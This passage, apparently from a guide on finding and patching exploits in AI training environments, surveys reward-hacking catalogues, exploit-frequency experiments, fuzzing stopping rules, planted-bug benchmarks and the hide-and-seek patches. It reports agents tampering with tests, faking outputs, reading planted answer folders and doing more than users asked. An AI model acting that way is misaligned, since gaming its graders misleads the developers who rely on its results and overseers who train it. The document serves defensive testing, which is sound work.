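| Reward gained | B: 1 point in 31 steps, when an honest delivery takes at least 90. A: no limit |
| Violated expectation | Solid objects never overlap by more than 1 centimeter |
| Patch | The reset creates a new bin |
| Regression test | Replay both files after every change to the simulator, and fail if a parcel overlaps the bin |

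The violated expectation should have its own field because people may later disagree about whether the behavior was a bug. For language models, the starting state includes the full prompt, since a hint in the prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. The shortest input that reproduces the exploit is the response itself, and the verifier can grade the saved text without the model generating it again.

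Video game players have had a good format for recording exploits for years. Tool-assisted speedruns, the preprogrammed kind found on TASVideos, are stored in files that list the buttons pressed in each frame and usually identify the exact versions of the game and emulator, so anyone with the same versions can watch the same run. Forward and colleagues mention one demonstration in which such inputs exploited memory errors to reprogram Super Mario World into a version of Super Mario Maker. They note that most other knowledge about glitches is shared by word of mouth and in private chats.

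Exact replay works because an emulated console does the same thing every time it is given the same inputs. A simulator that runs on several processor threads may not, so its records should also include how often each exploit works when replayed.

### What the existing catalogues leave out

The best-known catalogue is a spreadsheet kept by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. It collects cases of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 cases. Its columns give a title, a short description, a video or picture, the researchers, the original source, and who suggested the case. It has no columns for the version, seed, actions, cause or patch.

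Some of the descriptions explain the cause. For example, a code change accidentally reversed the signs of both a language model's reward and a penalty meant to keep its writing close to normal. The model still wrote fluent text, but it was obscene. The description of the Q\*bert bug, however, quotes the researchers as saying they don't know the cause. According to the entry on a reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge, the behavior may be an intended feature of the game.

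The titles also group cases by appearance, even when their causes differ. Seven begin with "Evolved creatures", including one about creatures that gain energy by clapping their body parts together, which exploits a collision bug, and one about creatures that grow tall and fall over to score well for speed, which exploits a badly chosen score. The entry about a robot arm that moves a table instead of the block on it is the closest to being reproducible, because it links to a public bug report for a named version of a public environment.

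The list, which was never meant as a bug tracker, has been very useful for showing people how often such failures happen. Short, entertaining descriptions suit that purpose better than seeds and version numbers.

*AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, covers fewer cases in more depth. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from the public record. The editors asked for stories on social media and approached researchers who had already told them one, for example over drinks at a conference. They checked details with the people involved and list the source of each account.

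These accounts often give enough detail to find the cause. One describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory although nobody has made it. The item is useless, but the reward code counted it. Someone with the right version of the game could try this by hand in a minute, but the account doesn't name the version. Other accounts leave out the crucial detail. One describes hide-and-seek agents pushing ramps through a wall at "just the right angle" but doesn't give the angle. Because the editors asked for surprising stories, ordinary exploits are probably underrepresented.

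The largest collection is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 unverified reports by users of AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into categories and rated the harm. Only 217, or 6 percent, are labeled "reward hacking", and 45 involve tampering with tests. The most common label, with 1,566 reports, is "overeagerness", which covers agents that do more than the user wanted.

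The accompanying essay, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, treats overeagerness as a related problem. It argues that models learned in training that finishing a task brings more reward than respecting safeguards. That may be true, but users see only what the agent did, and a vague instruction or a missing permission check could cause the same behavior. Tracing a report to a bug in training would require access to the training environments. Most of these cases would also be hard to reproduce, because they involved the user's own files and a model that the company may since have replaced.

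*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 successful exploits in 331 command-line tasks from public benchmarks, collected by asking three models to cheat. Each exploit comes with the original task and a full record of what the agent did, so other people could rerun it.

| Catalogue | Size | Can a stranger reproduce a case? |
|---|---|---|
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | 62 cases | Rarely, and only by following the link to the source |
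| Dharna and colleagues | 26 accounts | Sometimes, by trying the described steps by hand |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 reports | Hardly ever |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632 exploits | Yes |

Even this dataset records exploits rather than the bugs behind them, with about 11 exploits per task. Its categories describe what the agent did, such as faking the output or replacing a system program, so two agents that fake the output of the same task may be using different holes in its tests. The exploits are specific to each task, so the number of fixes needed is probably at least 331, one for each task.

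Asking for reproducible cases can still produce few good ones. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered prizes for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, though they judged submissions on more than reproducibility. Their write-up marks in red any wording in the winning prompts that nudged the model, a practice worth copying.

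### Will training find it?

A tester with 20 bugs should start with those that training is likely to reach and reinforce, and that would do the most damage. One rough way to combine these is

$$\text{priority} = \big(1-(1-p)^N\big) \times q \times h$$

where $p$ is the share of responses or episodes that use the exploit before training, $N$ is the number the run will produce, $q$ is the chance that training reinforces the exploit once it has appeared, and $h$ is the harm if it does. The first factor is the chance that the exploit appears at least once. It ignores how the policy changes during training, which can make an exploit much more or less likely.

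Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that help with $p$ and $q$. The company trained a one-billion-parameter language model on writing tasks and secretly added reward for using a particular word. In the first experiment, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Responses containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
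|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones take longer.

The evidence for rare words is weak. Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 responses and found "Tuesday" in one of them, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. The true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. The experiment also doesn't test exploits much rarer than these. At 128 responses per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 responses, so an exploit that appears once in a million responses would have about a 1.3 percent chance of turning up. In a run of ten million responses,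 it would almost certainly turn up. How rare an exploit must be to be safely ignored therefore depends on the length of the run.

In the other experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the model had to satisfy openly stated rules, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. Prime Intellect changed how the visible part of the reward worked:

| Visible reward | How it developed | Steps until half contained "silver" |
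|---|---|---|
| Only if every rule is met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the hidden word fastest when the visible task was hopeless or already solved. GRPO, the training method in *SimHack*, may explain this because it divides by the spread of the rewards when it scores responses. If the hidden word adds 0.1 to the reward, only one response in 16 contains it, and all 16 do equally well on the visible task, that response scores +3.9, the same as with the much larger bonus in *SimHack*. If the visible rewards instead have a standard deviation of 0.18, the word adds only about +0.5 to the score, and differences in real quality matter more.

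Adding a rule can make an exploit worse. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", the model took up the hidden word, "silver", more readily, even though it contains that letter. The ban made a high visible reward much harder to get but left the hidden reward available. Telling the model not to write about metals also backfired. Use of the word rose sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a model three times as large, the rise came at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

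Prime Intellect takes these results as a reason to treat reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. For a tester, the dynamics are mainly useful for deciding what to fix first, because without the hidden reward there would have been nothing to exploit under any training conditions. The company reports only one number for each setup, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. It also reports that the hidden reward varies most between responses just as hacking takes off. This is true almost by definition, because the company defines takeoff as the point where half the responses contain the word, and any yes-or-no quantity varies most when it is split evenly.

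The results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that the rate of hacking before training poorly predicted when hacking would become dominant. The difference may be due to the exploits. Any model can write "Tuesday", and doing so has little to do with how well the model follows the rules, whereas exploiting a programming task takes some skill and competes with solving the task honestly. EleutherAI's models rarely learned their planted exploits unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

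Whether the Minecraft agent used the trick with the useless items depended on its starting policy. After learning from a broad collection of videos, it used the trick and never learned to make a pickaxe. A version that had learned only from the first few minutes of games, when human players always craft their basic tools properly, did not use the trick. Once an agent can earn more by using real items, the trick lowers its reward.

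To estimate $p$, a tester can count how often an exploit appears in a few thousand responses from the model that will be trained. For $q$, the tester can look at the affected tasks. An exploit should move up the list if nearly all honest attempts at a task get the same reward, whether for passing or failing. Developers who make the tasks harder should therefore rank the exploits again, even if no code has changed. The tester can do a short training run for the most doubtful cases. Prime Intellect's example run took half an hour and cost 64 cents, though a small model will miss exploits that need more skill.

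### How much harm would it do?

Training on an exploit can make a model worse at its task, and what the model learns may also affect its behavior outside the environment, so an exploit that looks harmless can deserve a high rank. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a dataset of 8,993 tasks with exploits of varying seriousness. Models trained on examples of minor exploits became much more likely to use serious ones. The effect may be larger or smaller when models are trained with reinforcement learning instead.

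*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each case by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. This scale is useful for grading the behavior itself. A model that replaces a system program to fake a test result would score much higher than one that adds a keyword to satisfy a checker, even if both earn the same reward.

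Here is how three invented exploits would compare in a run of a million responses:

| Exploit | Rate before training | Expected appearances | What the model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the right number before giving a wrong answer | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | To hedge its answers |
| Overwriting the test file | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | To tamper with whatever grades it |
| Guessing the 40-bit password to the answer file | About 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | Nothing, because it won't happen |

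Training will almost certainly reinforce the first exploit. The second appeared ten times, which may or may not be enough for training to reinforce it, but it would be a far more dangerous habit in a model that later works on other people's computers. A developer with time for only one fix before the run should protect the test file. Fixing the password problem can wait, unless the model might find the password written down somewhere.

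## Deciding when to stop searching

The time since the last find is a poor guide to whether a search is finished. A search that has found nothing for a day may be finished, or it may be about to reach a part of the environment it has never seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had last found a new path through the code 18 minutes earlier. At the 24-hour mark, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer by then.

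### Testing as species discovery

Böhme took a better method from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest can't count the species that never turn up, but can estimate how common they are from the number of species that turned up only once or twice. In Böhme's model, each test input is a captured insect, and its species is how the program handled it, such as the path taken through the code. In a simulator, each episode is a capture that can contain many species, and a species is anything the search counts as new, such as a cell of a grid.

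Three quantities describe what the next run might bring:

- The residual risk $r$ is the chance that it triggers a bug not yet found.
- The discovery probability $m$ is the chance that it reaches at least one thing not seen before.
- The coverage rate $U$ is the average number of new things it reaches.

They always come in the same order:

$$r \le m \le U$$

Residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability, because any run that finds a new bug has found something new. It is usually lower, because most new things are harmless. The discovery probability can't exceed the coverage rate, because it counts a run only once however many new things the run reaches. Suppose one run in 100 enters an unexplored cave of 1,000 cells and the other 99 reach nothing new. The discovery probability is 0.01, but the coverage rate is 10 new cells per run.

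A tester can't calculate the residual risk directly without already knowing where the bugs are, but estimating the discovery probability gives an upper limit on that risk.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. It divides the number of things seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of runs, $n$:

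$$\hat m = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests this on a simplified version of Turing's problem. Each message uses one of 17,576 three-letter keys, and some keys are used more often than others. In 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message has a new key is 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of 1,000 further messages, 412 had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000 messages.

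The estimate works because the order of the messages is random. Any of the 2,000 could have come last, and the last message is a discovery only if no other message has the same key. The share of messages with a unique key is therefore a fair estimate of how often the last message would be a discovery.

In Böhme's experiment, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once after 63.6 million inputs. That gives an estimated discovery probability of about 7 in a million, or one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, which gives an estimate of one new path per 1.3 million inputs. In between, AFL found about 150 new paths, or one per 400,000 inputs, so the actual rate fell between the two estimates, as expected.

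A related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many species are still missing from the number seen once and the number seen twice, $f_2$:

$$\hat f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Estimates of the number of missing paths were less reliable. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of which it had taken exactly twice. The formula estimated that another 1,427 were missing, which would mean the search was 78 percent complete. After 24 hours, it estimated that about 107 were missing, or that the search was 98 percent complete. By the end of the week, AFL had found 448 more paths than at 12 hours and about 300 more than at 24. The first estimate was much too high and the second too low, so an estimate of 98 percent complete is a weak reason to stop searching.

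### Counting runs instead of discoveries

Good–Turing suits cases where each run contains one species. An episode in a simulator passes through hundreds of cells, and a single unusual one can produce a burst of things seen only once. Take five short episodes:

| Episode | Cells visited |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, D, E, F |
| 4 | A, C |
| 5 | A, B |

Three cells, D, E and F, appear exactly once, so Good–Turing gives 3/5 = 0.6. But all three come from episode 3. If any other episode had come last, it would have discovered no new cells, so a better estimate of the discovery probability is 1/5 = 0.2.

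Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, make this correction by counting the runs that contain a singleton, meaning a thing seen exactly once, instead of counting the singletons themselves:

$$\hat m_D = \frac{\text{runs that contain at least one singleton}}{n}$$

In their example, most runs of an imaginary program take a short route through 20 to 30 blocks of code, but a rare branch leads to routes about 1,000 blocks long. After 99 runs there are four singletons in two runs, so Good–Turing gives 0.04 and the corrected estimate is 0.02. The 100th run enters the rare branch for the first time, and the number of singletons jumps to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The corrected estimate rises only to 0.03, because just one more run contains a singleton. A similar jump in singletons would happen in a simulator the first time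 a robot fell through the floor and passed through hundreds of unvisited cells on its way down.

The correction doesn't require storing every run. The tester can keep a group of singletons for each run, remove a singleton when a later run also reaches it, and count the groups that aren't empty.

Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight real programs with a fuzzer whose coverage guidance they had switched off. They checked each estimate by running as many inputs again and counting how many reached something new. The corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. They also asked when a tester would stop if the rule were to wait until the estimate fell below a chosen threshold:

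| Program and threshold | Correct stopping time | Good–Turing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 1 in 1,000 | 6 minutes | 356 minutes | 7 minutes |
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 93 minutes | 355 minutes | 92 minutes |
| libpng, 1 in 10 million | 292 minutes | 565 minutes | 539 minutes |

Overall, Good–Turing wasted about seven times as much testing time. The correction helped least on libpng, a small program where few singletons occur together.

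Even a perfect estimate of the discovery probability can be far above the residual risk, because most new code contains no bug. On four programs with bugs the fuzzer could find, the corrected estimate's average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk, and Good–Turing's was 124 to 3,557 times.

When every run draws from the same distribution and the oracle reliably recognizes bugs, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit on the residual risk. If that risk were $r$, $n$ runs would all be clean with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $r \approx 3/n$. After 100,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the residual risk is below 3 in 100,000, no matter how many cells the search has visited only once. The discovery probability is still useful because it also covers exploits that the oracle can't recognize, if they involve something the search would count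 as new.

### Searches that learn as they go

All these estimates assume that each run draws from the same distribution. That is true of random play from a fixed start, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on the inputs it keeps, so its distribution changes. In the earlier example of a crash that needs four particular bytes, a random input triggers the crash about once in 4.3 billion tries. Once the fuzzer has an input with three of the bytes right, a mutation of that input triggers it about once in 1,000 tries. The tester could not have predicted this roughly four-million-fold increase from the early runs.

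Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the residual risk when the fuzzer is coverage-guided. The fuzzer might need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk.

They proposed two remedies, which Lee and Böhme later tested. One, the reset estimator, counts singletons only since the fuzzer last added an input to its corpus. It was still at least 100 times too low on every program. The other averages separate estimates for each input in the corpus, giving more weight to inputs the fuzzer picks more often. It was typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times with Lee and Böhme's correction. One reason is that a newly added input gets a high estimate until the fuzzer has tried mutating it. When deciding whether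 to stop, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but an estimate 33 times too high will keep a search running for a long time.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describe when to stop as an open question in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They plan to test a rule of waiting until the number of things seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. They expect coverage guidance to have little effect by then, so the tester can estimate how much the fuzzer could ever reach and continue until it gets there. They published the plan before running the experiments, so there are no results yet.

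This rule shows when an estimate might be trustworthy, but the search may still be incomplete. If every species were equally common, the two counts would become equal once the search had found each species twice on average, with about $e^{-2}$, or 14 percent, of species still missing. Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run had not reached this point after a day, with 95 paths found once and 42 found twice.

A tester can avoid much of the problem by separating the search from the estimate. The search can use saved states, mutation and anything else that helps it find bugs. The tester also runs a separate set of episodes with one fixed policy and ordinary resets, and uses only those for the statistics.

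### Each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much certainty a tester gains by using more computers, drawing on over four CPU years of fuzzing on nearly 300 programs. They modelled a fuzzer with twice as many machines as one that runs twice as fast, rather than running thousands of machines, and assumed that the machines share every discovery without overhead. Their results are therefore optimistic about the benefit of adding machines.

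On a set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the same bugs that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so a steady supply of them required exponentially more machines.

The explanation is that some bugs are much rarer than others. As with an exploit in a training run, if each input has probability $p$ of triggering a bug, the chance of seeing the bug at least once in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. This chance is close to zero when $n$ is much smaller than $1/p$ and close to one when $n$ is much larger. Suppose a program's bugs have chances of one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 4,000 and so on. A thousand inputs will probably find the first bug, and each doubling of the number of inputs will find roughly one more. Finding ten more bugs therefore takes about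 1,000 times as many inputs.

Developers can use this to estimate roughly how much machine time it will take to find more exploits. Suppose that going from 500 to 1,000 machine hours revealed two new exploits, counting those with the same cause as one. If the pattern continues, the next two will take another 1,000 hours, and the two after that will take 2,000. The developers can compare those hours with what they would lose if they discovered an exploit halfway through training and had to start again.

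The pattern depends on rarities being spread out in this way. If all the remaining bugs were equally rare, most of them would turn up around the same time. Some of the programs Böhme and Falk tested also departed from the pattern. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more branches than eight. On the XML library libxml2, discoveries per doubling increased partway through a three-month run. A burst of finds can therefore follow a quiet period, probably because the fuzzer has to get past some obstacle first.

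Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer can change how rare a bug is. In the invented platform level, saving the half-finished wall clip reduced the search from about a million tries to about 2,000, which is the same gain as doubling the number of machines nine times. When finds become rare, a tester should try different starting states or a different rule for what counts as new before buying more computing time.

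### From a clean test to a training run

In a footnote, Böhme warns that all the model's statistical claims hold only for inputs AFL can generate from its starting files. This is the main limitation for someone testing environments, because training produces different behavior from the search, and usually far more of it.

The amount alone can be decisive. Suppose an exploit has a chance of one in ten million per episode, and the policy never changes:

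| Episodes | Average number of encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a test) | 0.01 | 1 percent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 10 million | 1 | 63 percent |
| 100 million (a training run) | 10 | More than 99.99 percent |

The test would miss the exploit 99 times out of 100, but the exploit would occur about ten times during training before reinforcement made it more common. Plain sampling would take about 30 million episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once.

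Training also changes the policy, which can make an exploit much more likely before the agent has ever used it. Suppose a game character moves left or right at each step and gains speed by going right. If it goes right in at least 76 of the first 100 steps, it becomes fast enough to pass through a wall and reach a room full of coins. A random policy does this about once in 11 million episodes. But if the agent also earns a legitimate reward for getting closer to a goal on the right, training can teach it to go right more often, which makes the exploit more likely.

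| Chance of moving right at each step | Chance of passing through the wall |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in 11 million |
| 60 percent | 1 in 1,800 |
| 70 percent | 1 in 9 |

A batch of a few thousand episodes at 60 percent would probably contain the exploit, and training could then reinforce it directly. If the wall were on the left, the same training would instead make the exploit rarer than it was at the start.

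A clean test of 100,000 episodes with a fixed policy therefore provides one useful limit and leaves several questions open:

| Question | What the clean test shows |
|---|---|
| How likely is the tested policy to trigger an exploit that the oracle recognizes? | Less than about 3 in 100,000 per episode, with 95 percent confidence |
| How often could 100 million episodes with the same policy trigger one? | Up to about 3,000 times |
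| How likely is an exploit once training has changed the policy? | No limit |
| How likely is an exploit that the oracle doesn't recognize? | No limit |
| How many bugs are left? | No limit, since any number of very rare bugs could share the same small total risk |

Sampling from more than one policy helps with the third question. In the example with the wall, 100,000 episodes from a policy that goes right 60 percent of the time would trigger the exploit about 56 times. A short training run with the real reward will show which way the policy shifts, so the tester doesn't have to guess. The developers can then repeat the test on saved versions of the policy as the main run proceeds. Each test covers only the policy it used, so a clean result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next if the policy is changing quickly.

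Directed search helps with rare exploits because mutation from saved states may trigger them thousands of times more often than training would. But a search that finds nothing can't be used to estimate how often training would trigger an exploit, because nobody knows how much the search raised the chance of triggering the ones it missed.

### Planting bugs to see how many the search misses

A tester can also estimate how many bugs a search misses by planting known bugs and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the tester plants 20 bugs, and the search finds 15 of them and six others. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the search found about three quarters of them too, so there were about eight natural bugs and about two remain.

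The result is uncertain when the bug counts are small. If the search finds all 20 planted bugs, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the search finds at least 86 percent of bugs like them, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. If the search finds no natural bugs, the calculation gives zero remaining bugs no matter how poor the search was.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* shows how to plant a flaw in many environments at once. It adds a folder named `admin`, seemingly left by accident, to each of the 89 command-line tasks in the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.1. The folder contains the task's reference solution and its tests, with a note explaining what they are for. A monitor built into the operating system records any access to these files, so nobody has to judge from the agent's words whether it cheated. A script makes the changes. Running five agents on every task with five prompts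 cost about $2,500.

The table shows how often the agents opened the planted files with three of the prompts:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | General warning about vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

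The benchmark measures how agents behave when nobody has asked them to look for exploits, so its rates don't measure how well they could search. The rates do show that one clean run is weak evidence that a task has no exploit. With the ordinary prompt, even the agent that used the flaw most often left it alone in more than half the tasks. If the five agents behaved independently, all of them would leave it alone in about 10 percent of tasks. The real figure is probably higher, because agents cheat more on hard tasks and the same tasks are likely to be easy for all of them.

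A detection rate becomes more useful in combination with a guess at how common exploits are. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and confirmed exploits in 22 percent of them. In Terminal Bench 2.0, the share was 47 of 89, or 53 percent. Suppose a new task has a 53 percent chance of being exploitable, and planted bugs suggest that the search finds an exploit in 70 percent of exploitable tasks. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the task is exploitable falls to

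$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.30}{0.53 \times 0.30 + 0.47} \approx 0.25$$

With a detection rate of 31 percent, like that of Claude Opus 5 with the ordinary prompt, it would fall only to 44 percent.

These calculations are reliable only if natural bugs resemble the planted ones. A folder with the answers in it is much easier to notice than a subtle error in a scoring script. The monitor also misses any exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so the rates in the table are a lower limit on cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also compared four of the models on two other cheating benchmarks. One has impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the instructions, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of them. On the other, they cheated at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three did but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A tester should therefore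 plant several kinds of bug, calculate a separate detection rate for each, and not use the average to estimate the rate for kinds that nobody planted.

### When a stronger agent arrives

A search can also find no bugs because the searching agent isn't capable enough to find them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early demonstration of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four environments and trained agents on them, varying the agents' ability mostly by changing the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse at the real task. In four of those, performance dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

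In one environment, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway from a side road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the side road, so the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast but the stopped cars never arrived. A tester who used only small networks would have found nothing wrong and could not have predicted the change from the trend in their results.

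Nearly all of this concerns misspecified rewards rather than bugs. Pan and colleagues did find one bug by accident in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Some agents found a way to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. But larger networks mostly just flew better, and their real scores rose along with the flawed reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a clearer case of an agent becoming too capable for its environment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In a standard running task with a two-legged simulated cheetah, better optimization produced a cartwheeling gait so much faster than earlier ones that it broke the simulator.

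In a recent experiment with language models, Zeng and colleagues measured the gap more directly. An automatic system first moved the verifiers of 102 Terminal Bench tasks into a separate sandbox that agents couldn't modify. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then repeatedly looked for exploits in the tasks, and the system fixed the ones Luna found. The search on each task ended when Luna found no more exploits within its allowed attempts, or when the overall budget ran out. Stronger models tried to cheat at each stage, with and without access to the verifier's code. The table gives their success rates on the original tasks, after the separation, and after Luna's search.

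| Attacking model | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the separation alone prevented more than half of the successes without the code. Luna's search then reduced the remaining successes by about 60 percent for all three models. But Luna could read the code throughout, and stronger models that could also read it still succeeded in 40 to 63 percent of attempts. Some of those successes may come from tasks where the budget ran out before Luna finished, so they may not all be exploits that Luna looked for and missed.

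The gap is not always this large. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash. On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-chip code, the resulting fixes reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 76 percent to zero and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61 percent to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39 to 17 percent. KernelBench tasks all require the same kind of program, so one good fix can protect many of them, whereas each Terminal Bench task has its own tests and ways to cheat.

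When developers stop searching, they should therefore record which model they searched with, and they should search again before training a stronger one in the same environment. The model being trained also gets stronger during the run. Pan and colleagues found in Riverraid that longer training on a flawed reward first improved real performance and then reduced it. If no other available model is as capable as the one in training, its own checkpoints are the best models to search with. Developers can search with a copy of a checkpoint and discard the copy afterwards, as they would the model from a trial run.

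## Patching an environment and testing the patch

After confirming an exploit, developers can correct the faulty code, forbid the state that the exploit depends on, end the episode when that state occurs, penalize the behavior, or tighten the verifier. They can also leave the bug alone and watch what agents do with it. Any of these choices can have side effects, including new exploits, so the patched environment needs testing too.

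### How OpenAI patched hide-and-seek

The box-surfing agents come from an OpenAI experiment that went through several rounds of exploits. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored.

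The earliest versions of the hide-and-seek playground had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall during their head start and run backward forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers, and that this always won. According to OpenAI's video captions, which Packt Hub reproduced, hiders ran off with a box and learned to do this only in rare cases. Both accounts may be right, since a strategy can be hard to discover but always win once an agent learns it.

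The researchers put walls around the playground and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-meter square. The penalty may have been a backup in case agents got through the walls. It is only effective if it recurs, because a hider who stays out of sight for all 144 scoring steps earns 144 points, far more than a single deduction of 10. If the simulator deducts 10 at every step spent outside, a hider who runs away loses a net 9 points per step even while hidden.

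Once the agents could no longer run away, they learned the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage.

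Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes. A seeker would climb a locked ramp, step onto a box beside it, grab the box and push itself toward the hiders' fort. Agents could push themselves without touching the ground, so the box moved along with the seeker holding it.

The researchers left the box-surfing bug in place. Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that they hadn't expected it but found it "exciting". By about 458 million episodes, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes before building. This only partly made up for the lack of a patch. The hiders' reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

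Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the playground at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The walls stopped hiders from running away, but they also let hiders dispose of ramps on the other side, because the penalty for going outside covered agents but not objects. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking objects outside.

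### Choosing a repair

The ramp exploit shows how the options differ:

| Response | What it would mean for the ramp | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the code | Calculate collisions in smaller time steps | Every other collision changes slightly, and episodes take longer |
| Forbid the state | Put the ramp back in its last legal position | Agents may exploit the correction |
| End the episode | Stop as soon as a ramp crosses the wall | A losing team can escape by pushing a ramp through |
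| Penalize the behavior | Deduct points from the hiders | Hiders still do it if they gain more than they lose |
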